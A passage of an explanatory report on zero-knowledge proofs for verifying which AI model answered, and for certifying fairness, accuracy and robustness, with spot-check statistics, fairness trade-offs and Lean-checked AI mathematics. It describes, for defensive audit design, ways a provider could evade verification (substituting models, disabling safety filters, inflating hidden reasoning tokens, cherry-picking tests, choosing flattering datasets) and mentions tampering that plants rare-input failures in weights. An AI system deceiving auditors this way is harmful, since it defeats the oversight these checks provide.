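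South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, propose using the same commitment for the test and for later answers. With an independent auditor, this would work as follows:

1. The provider publishes the commitment c and the architecture.
2. The auditor sends test questions. The provider returns each answer with a proof against c, and the auditor checks the proofs and scores the answers.
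3. The auditor publishes the score together with c.
4. A customer looks up c in the auditor's report and checks the proof of their own answer against it.

If all the proofs are valid, the test answers and the customer's answer match the same weights, because the provider cannot find a second set of weights that opens the commitment c. At FlashProve's speed for batches of 24, proving 1,000 short test answers would take one GPU about 2.6 hours and cost roughly $10.

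This would be especially useful for models that outsiders cannot query. South and colleagues give as examples software that screens résumés and models that police forces use internally. A rejected job applicant could not test the screening model, but could check that the decision came from the model an auditor had examined. At a workshop in May 2026, researchers gave particular attention to proving which version of a model is running. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, describes this as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

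Each step is necessary. If the provider does not prove its test answers, it can run a better model for the auditor than for its customers. The published score would then be for a model that customers never use, even if every customer later receives valid proofs.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the audited model answered if the provider can give different customers different commitments. For example, a provider might have a large model with commitment c₁, which the auditor tested, and a small one with commitment c₂. It could give c₁ to journalists and large companies and c₂ to everyone else. All the proofs would be valid, and no customer would see anything wrong. Customers could discover the substitution only by comparing their commitments with each other or with the auditor's report. They therefore need to get the commitment from a source that shows everyone the same value, such as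 a public log, rather than from the provider's reply.

Updating even one of a model's weights produces a completely different commitment. A verifier can't tell from the commitments whether the model was slightly corrected or replaced. The auditor's result applies only to the old version, so someone has to decide whether to repeat the test after each update.

A provider using FlashProve also has to replace its commitment about every 16 million requests, even if the weights stay the same. The new commitment contains new random values, so outsiders cannot tell that the weights are unchanged. The provider would have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights, or the auditor would have to test the model again.

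The auditor must also publish the architecture and the settings used in the test. The same weights can behave differently if the system prompt changes or the provider cuts off the beginning of a long conversation.

South and colleagues write that an attestation of a model's test results is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A provider could also run many tests and publish only the best results. Tang notes that outsiders currently cannot confirm that a published test transcript is complete, and proofs for the published answers would not reveal any that were left out.

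### What lies outside the proof

In a blog post on verifiable inference, Kind separates four guarantees that a chat service's customer might want: the requested model ran, it received the customer's input unchanged, it used the requested settings, and the customer received its output unchanged. A proof of inference covers all four only if the statement being proven includes the settings and the customer checks the proof using the exact text they sent and received.

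Providers usually add a hidden system prompt before the customer's text. The model processes both, so a proof that covers only the customer's text would not match the calculation. The provider can disclose the system prompt or include a commitment to it in the statement. FlashProve-Next uses a commitment, which lets customers confirm that the hidden prompt has not changed but does not show them what it contains. The prompt could tell the model to recommend the provider's products.

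Some services send easy questions to a small model and difficult ones to a large model. If customers have the commitments for both models, a proof shows which model an answer matches, but not whether the provider followed its routing rule. To prove that, the provider would also have to commit to the rule and prove how it applied to each question.

When a model uses tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, the results become part of its input. The proof shows that the model's answer follows from a particular search result, but the provider could have invented that result. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that tool outputs are true.

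Many services also run a filter after the model, which can block or rewrite an answer. A rewritten answer no longer matches the proof, and the proof for an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the filter ran. If an auditor tested a model together with its safety filter and found the combination safe, the provider could later switch off the filter and all its proofs would still be valid. Song notes that the provider can make a separate commitment to a filter that is itself a model.

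Some models write a long chain of reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees. According to *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a provider can overstate the number of these hidden reasoning tokens without leaving any sign in the output. A proof that covers only the visible answer cannot reveal this, so the proven statement must also include the number of hidden tokens.

The proof also does not show where the input came from. A customer who typed a question knows the input is genuine, but others who rely on the answer may not. Suppose a hospital shows a patient a proof that an approved model found no fracture in an X-ray. The proof is just as valid if the X-ray belongs to someone else. The patient would need separate evidence about the image, such as a digital signature from the scanner.

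### How many answers need a proof?

A provider can save most of the cost by proving only a random sample of its answers. If it substitutes another model in a share q of its answers, and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a provider substitutes the model in 5% of answers, 60 checks have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one substitution. The number of checks needed depends on the rate of cheating and the required confidence but, as Guo and colleagues point out, not on how many requests the provider handles.

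| Share of answers substituted | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Low rates of substitution are harder to detect from the answers' text alone. *API-TAIL* treats them as the difficult case, because the provider saves money while leaving most answers untouched. If a provider substitutes 10% of its answers, 200 random checks with proofs would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing it.

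Checks that allow for floating-point differences can be less conclusive. In the system that Guo and colleagues propose, the provider proves how far the scores behind each token are from those of a full-precision reference model. The auditor then looks for unusual differences across many answers. In their hypothetical example, a check detects a substituted answer only 1% of the time. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching it, which is still a small number for a service with millions of customers.

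At FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times, proving one answer in a thousand adds about 7 to 9% to the GPU time the provider spends on inference. Proving one in ten thousand adds less than 1%. These figures assume that the provider proves the selected answers in batches. Proving them one at a time would take about six times as much GPU time.

### When spot checks work

The provider must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove, or it could use the advertised model only for those. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cannot distinguish the auditor's requests from everyone else's. An auditor who always uses the same account or sends standard benchmark questions would violate that assumption. A safer method is to select from real customers' answers after the provider has delivered them, using random numbers the provider cannot predict.

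The selection must also include every kind of answer. FlashProve cannot handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, so a provider that used a different model only for longer requests would never fail a check.

Once the verifier has selected an answer, the provider must not be able to change it. The customer can keep the prompt and the reply, and the provider can digitally sign both when it sends them. The signature stops both sides from later disputing the text, but it does not show which model answered.

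A missing proof has to count as a failed check, because a provider that could blame a technical fault would do so whenever the check selected a substituted answer. This rule is fair only if honest providers can prove nearly all of their answers. Song's target is at most one failure in about a million.

The provider also has to lose more from being caught than it gains from cheating. If the verifier checks one answer in a thousand and each substituted answer saves the provider 1 cent, the penalty for each substitution caught must be more than $10, or cheating pays on average. Losing a large customer would usually cost far more than that.

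Small customers get little protection from their own checks. A customer who receives 1,000 answers and checks one in a thousand makes about one check, so if the provider substitutes the model in 5% of those answers, the customer has about a 5% chance of noticing. Customers can pool their results, but even a large pool may miss a provider that cheats only one customer.

A provider that substitutes 5% of its answers has less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 60 checks, but passing them does not make it 95% likely that the provider is honest. Passing also doesn't show whether any particular unchecked answer came from the advertised model. An attacker who alters a single important reply will probably escape a random check.

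For such cases, South and colleagues suggest letting customers demand a proof of any answer that looks suspicious. The proof covers only that answer. They suggest that the customer, the provider or whichever side turns out to be wrong could pay for it.

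## How can a proof certify a model's accuracy, fairness or robustness?

A proof of inference covers one answer. Buyers and regulators usually want to know how a model behaves across many answers, such as how often it is right or whether it rejects more women than men. One way to prove such a property is to run the committed model on a dataset, prove every answer, and then prove the score calculated from those answers. The other is to derive the property from the weights, which can also cover untested inputs.

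### Five measures

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. Let ŷ be the model's decision (1 for yes, 0 for no), y the correct decision (1 if the applicant would repay) and s the applicant's group, a or b.

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions among N applicants:

accuracy = (number of applicants with ŷ = y) / N

Demographic parity compares how often the two groups get a yes. The gap between them is

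|Pr[ŷ = 1 | s = a] − Pr[ŷ = 1 | s = b]|

and a certificate usually shows that this gap is no larger than some public threshold θ. Equalized odds compares only people with the same correct outcome:

Pr[ŷ = 1 | y, s = a] = Pr[ŷ = 1 | y, s = b],  for y = 0 and for y = 1

These measures can conflict. If 60 of 100 applicants in group a and 40 of 100 in group b would repay, a model that approves exactly those 100 people has 100% accuracy and satisfies equalized odds, but its demographic parity gap is 0.2.

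*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) defines individual fairness as a guarantee that any two people who differ only in a legally protected attribute, such as gender or race, receive the same treatment. For a model f, this means f(x) = f(x′) for every such pair x and x′.

Local robustness means that small changes to an input x₀ leave the result unchanged:

f(x) = f(x₀)  for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

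Here ‖x − x₀‖ is the largest change to any single feature. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital model that should not change a patient's risk level because of a typo in the reported symptoms.

A prover can calculate accuracy and the two group measures by counting decisions. Robustness covers every input within a range, as does individual fairness if it has to hold for all possible applicants, and there are usually too many of these inputs to test one by one.

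### Proving a score on a dataset

In the attestations that South and colleagues proposed in 2024, the provider proves each test answer and then decides how much to publish. The simplest option is to publish all the proofs and let readers calculate the score. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test set take up less than 100 megabytes.

Publishing every answer helps competitors imitate the model, but it also lets auditors calculate statistics the provider did not report. South and colleagues mention face recognition, where a good overall score can hide much better accuracy for white and male faces. To keep the answers private and publish only the score, the provider can make one further proof that all the individual proofs are valid and that the answers produce the stated score.

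Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, describe how to count inside a proof. For demographic parity, it works as follows:

1. The provider commits to the model and the dataset.
2. For each person in the dataset, it proves the model's decision.
3. It keeps four hidden counters: the number of people in each group (N_a and N_b) and the number of approvals in each group (c_a and c_b). The proof updates all four for every person and adds zero to those of the other group, so the verifier cannot tell which group the person belongs to.
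4. At the end, the provider proves that |c_a/N_a − c_b/N_b| ≤ θ.

If the provider chooses the dataset, however, it can pick one on which an unfair model looks fair. Franzese and colleagues point out that an earlier system, Confidential-PROFITT, has this weakness. It proves that a provider trained a decision tree, or a random forest of such trees, with a particular fair algorithm, but it does not check whether the training data resemble the real customers. Even an honestly chosen dataset can become outdated. A later version of their work, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), notes that certificates based on fixed data no longer guarantee fairness once the customers change.

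### Auditing the decisions customers receive

OATH therefore certifies the model on a dataset first and later audits the provider's real decisions. While the service runs, the customer signs each query and the provider signs each answer. The customer also sends the auditor a hash of both, which reveals nothing about their content. This exchange takes about a quarter of a second and involves no zero-knowledge proof. If the records later disagree, the signatures show who changed them.

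In the audit, the provider commits to all its queries and answers and proves that the parity gap across them is below θ. The auditor then picks ν queries at random from each group. For each one, the provider proves that the certified model gave the recorded answer and that the record matches the customer's hash.

The chance of catching a dishonest provider follows the same formula as for random checks on model substitution. Suppose a provider wants to misstate the gap by ε. Changing one answer in group a shifts that group's approval rate by only 1/N_a, so the provider has to falsify at least a share ε/2 of the answers in one of the groups. The auditor therefore catches it with probability at least

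1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 checks per group, a provider that misstates the gap by 0.01 escapes detection in about one in 190 million audits, and one that misstates it by 0.0025 escapes in fewer than 1% of audits.

Sampling each group separately protects minorities. If group b makes up 1% of customers, a provider can shift the gap by 0.01 if it falsifies one answer in 10,000. An auditor who spread 7,600 checks evenly over all customers would miss this 47% of the time.

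For simple logistic regression models, the audit took about 5,000 seconds on a laptop, most of it spent matching records to the customers' hashes. For an image network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimated about 112 days of proving per million customer queries, because certification and audit together need almost 18,000 proofs of around nine minutes each. Proofs have since become much faster. At FlashProve's batch speed of 9.3 seconds per request, 18,000 proofs would take about 46 hours on one GPU, for a model more than 9,000 times as large as the image network.

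OATH relies on customers to report their data truthfully, including their protected attribute, and on the provider not colluding with customers or the auditor.

### Certifying a range of inputs

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies individual fairness without revealing the model. It works on small ReLU networks, in which each neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. The difficulty is the number of patterns, which can reach 1,024 in a network with 10 neurons and more than a million in one with 20.

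The largest network in FairProof's experiments had about 130 parameters, and each customer waited about four minutes for a proof. When Zhong and colleagues tried FairProof on a digit-recognition network with 20 hidden neurons, all five attempts to generate a proof failed. Four ran for more than an hour without finishing, and the fifth needed more than 512 gigabytes of memory.

Interval arithmetic avoids listing the patterns. It replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Take a model with two inputs, income x₁ = 4 and savings x₂ = 1, which approves a loan if its score is at least zero:

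score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For this applicant, the score is 5 − 3 = 2. If both inputs can change by up to 0.1, the first term lies between 4.8 and 5.2 and the second between 2.8 and 3.2. The score is then between 1.6 and 2.4, so this single calculation shows that the model approves the loan for every input in the range.

The ranges can be too wide, though. If the inputs can change by up to 0.6, the same method gives a score between −0.4 and 4.4, so it cannot certify the decision. The true range is 0.8 to 3.2, because x₁ cancels out and the score is 2x₂. Interval arithmetic misses the cancellation because it treats the two terms as unrelated. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) explains that researchers accept such over-approximation because any certificate the method issues must be correct, but the method does not have to identify every robust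 input.

A more precise method keeps track of where each uncertainty comes from. It writes the inputs as 4 + 0.6e₁ and 1 + 0.6e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. The two terms become 5 + 0.6e₁ + 0.6e₂ and 3 + 0.6e₁ − 0.6e₂. Their difference is 2 + 1.2e₂, which gives the correct range of 0.8 to 3.2. If a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, the method replaces ReLU with a linear approximation and adds another uncertain term to cover the error.

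### How rounding can make a certificate false

These calculations assume exact real numbers, but a proof system rounds them to fixed-point integers. Suppose the inputs in the example can change by up to 1.02. Savings can then fall to −0.02, which gives a score of −0.04, and the model rejects the loan. If the proof system rounds to the nearest tenth, the lower bound of −0.04 becomes 0.0. The rounded bound passes the check that the score never falls below zero, so the verifier accepts a certificate for a decision that can change.

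The proof is cryptographically valid, but it shows only that the prover carried out the rounded calculation, which does not establish robustness. Baluta and colleagues describe this as an overlooked gap in earlier protocols. They say it is worse in zero-knowledge proofs than in ordinary software because fixed-point arithmetic in a finite field loses more precision.

Their system, Azkaban, published in September 2026, closes the gap with sound interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the true value always stays inside the range. In the example, −0.04 becomes −0.1 and the check correctly fails. Every rounding widens the range slightly, so the method will also reject some inputs that are robust.

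Azkaban applies this to the method that tracks uncertainties and provides efficient ways to prove the inner products and divisions that method needs. It also prevents the proof from leaking information through the non-linear functions. Whether a neuron's range lies above zero, below zero or across it depends on the secret weights, so a proof that visibly treated these cases differently would reveal something about the weights.

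Baluta and colleagues report end-to-end proving times up to two orders of magnitude shorter than those of the best earlier protocol for individual fairness. Azkaban also handles much larger networks, including convolutional ones, and can certify robustness as well as fairness.

Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, is faster than Azkaban and has much smaller proofs, but it does not close the rounding gap. It uses the CROWN algorithm, which encloses each non-linear function between two straight lines over its input range. The prover searches for good lines outside the proof, then proves only that they enclose the function.

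Four checks are enough to show that an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid does not cross a line within a given range. The distance between the curve and the line can be smallest only at the two ends of the range or where their slopes are equal, and an S-shaped curve has at most two points with any given slope. For other curves, checking a few points would not normally rule out a crossing between them.

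On one processor core, PANDA took 226 seconds to certify one image for a ReLU network with 2.9 million parameters, and about 10 seconds to check the proof. CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds. In the tests, PANDA certified every case that CROWN certified, and for the large networks its bounds differed from CROWN's by at most about 6%. This suggests that the rounding errors are usually small, but it does not guarantee that they are harmless in every case. The published code leaves out the zero-knowledge part, so a provider could not yet use it to keep its weights secret.

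Each of these robustness certificates covers a single input, so certifying 10,000 test images at 226 seconds each would take 26 days on one core.

### Bounding unfairness from the weights

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, certify group fairness without running the model on anyone's data. Their bound uses the weights and two statistics about the population, which could come from a census. For each feature, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Δ is the furthest that anyone's value lies from their own group's average. For logistic regression, which multiplies the features by weights w and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1, the bound is

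gap ≤ L · |w · δ| + 2L · (|w| · Δ)

where |w| contains the weights without their minus signs. L is the steepest slope of the scoring function, which is 0.25. The first term is the effect of the difference between the average members of the two groups. The second allows for people who are far from average.

With weights (2, −1), average differences (0.2, 0.1) and maximum distances (0.8, 0.8), the first term is 0.25 · 0.3 = 0.075 and the second is 0.5 · 2.4 = 1.2, so the bound is 1.275. The gap can never be larger than 1, so this bound does not rule out any possible gap.

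For a deep network, the calculation proceeds layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the difference between the groups by the weight matrix's spectral norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector, and adds an allowance for the spread within the groups. Computing the spectral norm of an n-by-n matrix inside a proof would take on the order of n³ steps. FairZK's prover instead computes it outside the proof, along with the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions it stretches without turning. Proving that these values are correct takes only about n² steps. The proof also shows that the eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, because a dishonest prover could otherwise repeat one with a small stretch and leave out the one with the largest.

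With this method, FairZK proved a fairness score for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on one core of a MacBook Air. The proof was about 1.2 gigabytes and took 16 seconds to check. FairZK was between 3.1 and 1,789 times faster than proving inferences on a dataset. The largest speedup was for logistic regression on a dataset of 45,222 people, where proving took 3 milliseconds instead of 5.4 seconds. The smallest was for a small neural network on a dataset of 1,000 people.

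The bounds are very loose. For one network trained on income data, the real gap was 0.138 and the bound was 98.37. Every bound that Zhang and colleagues report for their test models is above 1, so none proves that a gap is small. They suggest using the bound as a relative score, since it was lower for fairer models of the same design. Even then, the score can be a crude guide. From one income network to another, the real gap fell from 0.095 to 0.007, but the bound fell only from 56.99 to 54.79.

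A provider could also lower the bound without making its decisions fairer. The bound applies to the average scores of the two groups, but a bank might approve everyone who scores above 0.5. In the logistic regression example, dividing both weights by 100 reduces the bound from 1.275 to about 0.013. All the scores move closer to 0.5, but none crosses it, so every applicant gets the same decision as before.

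### From small networks to language models

| System | What it certifies | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Individual fairness for one customer | About 130 parameters | About 4 minutes |
| OATH | Group fairness of real decisions | 42.5 million parameters (estimated) | About 112 days per million queries |
| FairZK | A bound on the demographic parity gap | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
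| PANDA | Robustness around one input | 2.9 million parameters | 226 seconds with ReLU |

Llama 4 Maverick, the model in FlashProve's tests, has about 8,500 times as many parameters as FairZK's largest network and about 140,000 times as many as PANDA's. Over-approximation also tends to build up from layer to layer, which loosens the bounds. For large language models, proving the answers to a benchmark is therefore much more realistic than deriving a property from the weights.

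Before a provider can prove a full benchmark run, the auditor has to fix the questions, prompts, settings and scoring rule, so that the provider cannot leave out bad answers. The provider then proves that the model produced every answer and that the scoring followed the rule. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because the proof only has to compare one token with the correct one. Programming tasks are harder because scoring them requires running the code the model wrote on test cases, and the proof would have to cover those runs too. If a second model grades the answers, the provider also has to prove that model's inference.

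FlashProve would need roughly 36 hours on one GPU to generate proofs for a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,000 short questions, about the size of the widely used MMLU. This would cost about $140, and the proofs would take up around 263 gigabytes. An auditor could check them in about three and a half hours by running one check on each of 24 processor threads, if the computer had enough memory.

OATH's approach to auditing could greatly reduce the computation this takes. The provider would first commit to all 14,000 answers and publish its score. The auditor would then choose which answers the provider has to prove. A provider that overstated its accuracy by one percentage point would have to falsify at least 1% of the answers, and 299 random checks would catch this 95% of the time. Those proofs would take about 46 minutes of GPU time.

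Long answers are a bigger problem than a large number of questions. If a model writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers a question, the text is too long for both FlashProve and Sable, so neither system can prove the model's score.

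## Why can a certified model still be unfair or wrong?

A certificate of fairness or accuracy proves that a committed model achieved a particular score on a particular dataset. Whether the model treats real customers fairly also depends on who those customers are, how many people the dataset contained and which measure of fairness the certificate uses. Similarly, a proof of inference shows that the model computed its answer correctly, but that answer can still be false.

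### When customers differ from the dataset

Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who earns more than $50,000 a year. The lender certifies it on 1,000 people, 500 from each of two groups. In both groups, 250 people earn more than $50,000, so the approval rates are equal and the demographic parity gap is zero. The lender proves this, and the verifier accepts the proof.

Among the people who then apply for loans, 60% of group a and 30% of group b earn more than $50,000, so the gap is 30 percentage points. The model has not changed, and every decision can come with a valid proof. The certificate is still true because it describes only the 1,000 people in the dataset.

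This can happen even if the lender doesn't cheat. The dataset may come from a different city, or the lender's advertising may have reached mostly well-paid people in one group and mostly low-paid people in the other. The verifier cannot tell from the proof whether the lender picked the 1,000 people to get this result.

A better model would not remove the problem. FairZK (Zhang et al.) notes that only a trivial model, such as one that approves everyone or decides at random, is fair for all possible inputs. If a model approves some people and rejects others, there could always be a population in which it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

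One solution is for the auditor to supply the data. Franzese and colleagues write that OATH, their auditing system, could easily work this way, but collecting data takes time and money, and a dishonest auditor could choose data that make a fair lender fail. The auditor would also have to keep the data secret until the lender had committed to its model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that many published certification schemes rest on assumptions that fail in practice, and it recommends testing on fresh data independent of both the model and its training data.

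Fresh data can still come from the wrong population. If the auditor surveys a random sample of the region's residents, the result measures how the model would treat residents, but the lender's actual gap depends on who applies. FairZK's bound has the same weakness if its population statistics come from a census.

Auditing the lender's real decisions, as OATH does, avoids this mismatch and would reveal the 30-point gap, but only after the lender has made those decisions. If 1,000 people from each group applied, the lender has already turned down 700 in group b. The next applicants may be different again, so the auditor has to keep auditing.

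A live audit also requires the lender to record each applicant's group, which some lenders avoid doing. OATH needs applicants to take part, and the auditor learns some broad demographic facts about the lender's customers.

Someone must also check that the applicants exist. Franzese and colleagues assume that the lender cannot invent customers. If it could, it could add 750 fictitious high earners to the 1,000 real applicants in group b. The records would then show 1,050 approvals out of 1,750, or 60%, and the gap would disappear.

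### How precise is the measured gap?

Even if the auditor picks people at random from the lender's real applicants, the gap in the sample will differ somewhat from the gap among all applicants. For approval rates p_a and p_b and samples of n_a and n_b people, the difference is usually no more than

1.96 · √(p_a(1 − p_a)/n_a + p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b)

where "usually" means in about 95% of samples. With 500 people per group and approval rates near 50%, this margin is 6.2 points. A measured gap of zero is therefore compatible with a real gap of about 6 points in either direction.

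Suppose a certificate requires a gap of at most 5 points. A model with a real gap of 8 points would pass in about 17% of samples, and a model with no gap at all would fail in about 11%. If the lender could draw ten samples and publish only the best, the model with the 8-point gap would pass about 85% of the time.

Larger samples help, but halving the margin takes four times as many people.

| People per group | Margin of error for the gap |
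|---|---|
| 500 | 6.2 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points |
| 20,000 | 1.0 point |

The margin of error is larger for small groups. If only 50 of the 1,000 people in a sample are from group b, it rises to about 14 points.

The lender can account for this uncertainty by proving that the measured gap plus the margin is below 5 points. This adds only a few operations to a proof that already covers thousands of decisions. With 500 people per group and approval rates near 50%, no model could pass, because the margin alone is more than 5 points. With 5,000 per group, a model would pass if its measured gap were below 3 points.

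OATH counts all of a lender's past decisions, so its audit has no sampling error for those decisions. It uses random checks to confirm that the certified model made the decisions and that nobody falsified the records.

The margin accounts only for random sampling error. If 30% of group b's real applicants earn more than $50,000, a random sample of 500 would almost never contain 250 who do. The lender's original dataset must therefore have come from a different population, which no margin of this kind would have revealed.

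### Which kind of fairness?

Suppose the lender now has a large, representative dataset and replaces its income rule with a model that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. The model gives everyone a score of either 80% or 20%, and the lender approves those with 80%. With 400 people in each group, the results might be as follows:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80%, would repay | 240 | 80 |
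| Score of 80%, would default | 60 | 20 |
| Score of 20%, would repay | 20 | 60 |
| Score of 20%, would default | 80 | 240 |

The scores are equally reliable for both groups. In each group, exactly 80% of the people who score 80% would repay, and exactly 20% of those who score 20% would, a property statisticians call calibration. But the lender rejects 20 of the 260 people in group a who would repay (8%) and 60 of the 140 in group b (43%).

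The lender could obtain a valid certificate that its scores are calibrated, and a critic could obtain an equally valid one showing that its errors fall mainly on group b.

A more sophisticated model could not satisfy both sides unless its predictions were perfect. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who would default. It proves that all three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the two groups have the same base rate, here the share of people who would repay.

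The proof is short. Let μ be a group's base rate, y the average score of those who would repay and x the average score of those who would default. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to μ, so

μ · y + (1 − μ) · x = μ

which rearranges to

μ / (1 − μ) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right side is the same, so the left side must be too, which means the base rates are equal. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the right side becomes 0/0 and the model predicts every outcome perfectly. In the example, the base rates are 65% and 35%, and the average score of people who would repay is 75% in group a and 54% in group b.

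The result applies to scores from human experts as well as from algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Alexandra Chouldechova published a related result for yes-or-no decisions at about the same time. If v is the share of approved applicants who would repay, then

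share of defaulters approved = μ/(1 − μ) · (1 − v)/v · share of repayers approved

In the example, v is 80% in both groups. If the lender kept v at 80% and also approved the same share of repayers in each group, it would have to approve different shares of defaulters because the groups' base rates differ.

These conflicts were central to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The tool's defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. The two sides were measuring different things, as Kleinberg and colleagues explain. Zero-knowledge proofs could have confirmed both sets of figures, but they would not have settled the dispute.

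*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also concludes that "you can't have it all" when base rates are unequal and predictions are imperfect, and it describes the difficult choices this leaves to stakeholders.

Group fairness can also conflict with individual fairness. OATH achieves group fairness by setting a separate score threshold for each group. For the original income rule, this could mean requiring an income of $55,000 for group a and $42,000 for group b. Two people who both earn $50,000 would then get different decisions if they belong to different groups. The lender could get a certificate for demographic parity but not for individual fairness.

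A regulator can at least choose the measure in advance, so the lender cannot pick the most flattering one. The lender could instead prove all eight numbers in the table. Anyone could then calculate each group measure, but competitors would also learn about the lender's customers and default rates.

Some of those numbers are hard to obtain for real decisions, because a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The lender can estimate this, or approve a few low-scoring applicants at random and see whether they repay, but either way the proof depends on the quality of that estimate or experiment.

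The recorded outcomes can also be misleading. Kleinberg and colleagues describe risk tools that predict future arrests. If police arrest people from one group more readily for the same behaviour, a model can predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about who commits crimes. A proof about such a model uses the outcomes in the dataset without checking whether they reflect who committed crimes.

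### Correctly computed wrong answers

If a model summarises a contract and leaves out an important termination clause, the provider can still prove that the committed model produced that summary.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student, Bob, who knows that a language model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. He asks it an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Suppose the provider proves both the score and that the same model answered his question. If the question resembles those in the benchmark, Bob has good reason to think 42 is probably right, but he cannot tell whether his question is one the model gets wrong.

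For most questions, this link to a model with a known track record is the most that a proof of inference can offer.

A good track record can also hide a serious flaw. Bad training data or deliberate tampering might make a model fail only on rare inputs. If one input in a million triggers the failure, a benchmark of 14,000 questions has a 1.4% chance of including such an input. The flaw is part of the committed weights, so the provider can prove that a harmful answer came from those weights as easily as it can for a good answer.

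The commitment becomes more useful once someone discovers the flaw. If the customer has a valid proof, the provider cannot deny that this version of the model gave a harmful answer. A hospital that kept its proofs could also identify every other answer from the same version and have doctors review those cases.

### Answers that anyone can check

Some answers can be checked without any evidence about the model. If a model gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer.

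Formal mathematical proofs allow the same kind of check on a much larger scale. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines in the proof language Lean. Nobody could read that much in a day, but in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, Lean's users and developers confirmed four things:

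1. **The formal statement is correct.** It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several independent checking programs accepted it. Two of these programs come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming the standard axioms of set theory.

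Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on university servers and provides the scripts so anyone can repeat it. The check did not require Claude's weights or a commitment to them. A proof of inference could have shown that Claude wrote the code, but would not have made the theorem any more certain.

People can be sure that a theorem is true long before they understand why. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's draft explanation of the proof was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

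### Is it the right theorem?

Software can check almost everything about a Lean proof except whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Palomar* that a reader has to confirm that the code passes Lean's checks, that nobody has added extra axioms as a "cheat", and that the formal statement matches the informal claim. Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs, is meant to make this easier for non-experts.

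A checked proof can fail to match the claim it accompanies even if nobody intends to mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture itself.

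In a newer example from topology, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026 by constructing an "exotic" sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers the existence of one such sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also conclude that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof does not cover.

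The papers contain a second argument for the main result, which at first had no Lean proof. It builds on *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), in which Kim Morrison joked that it might be nonsense without a Lean proof and invited others to help write one.

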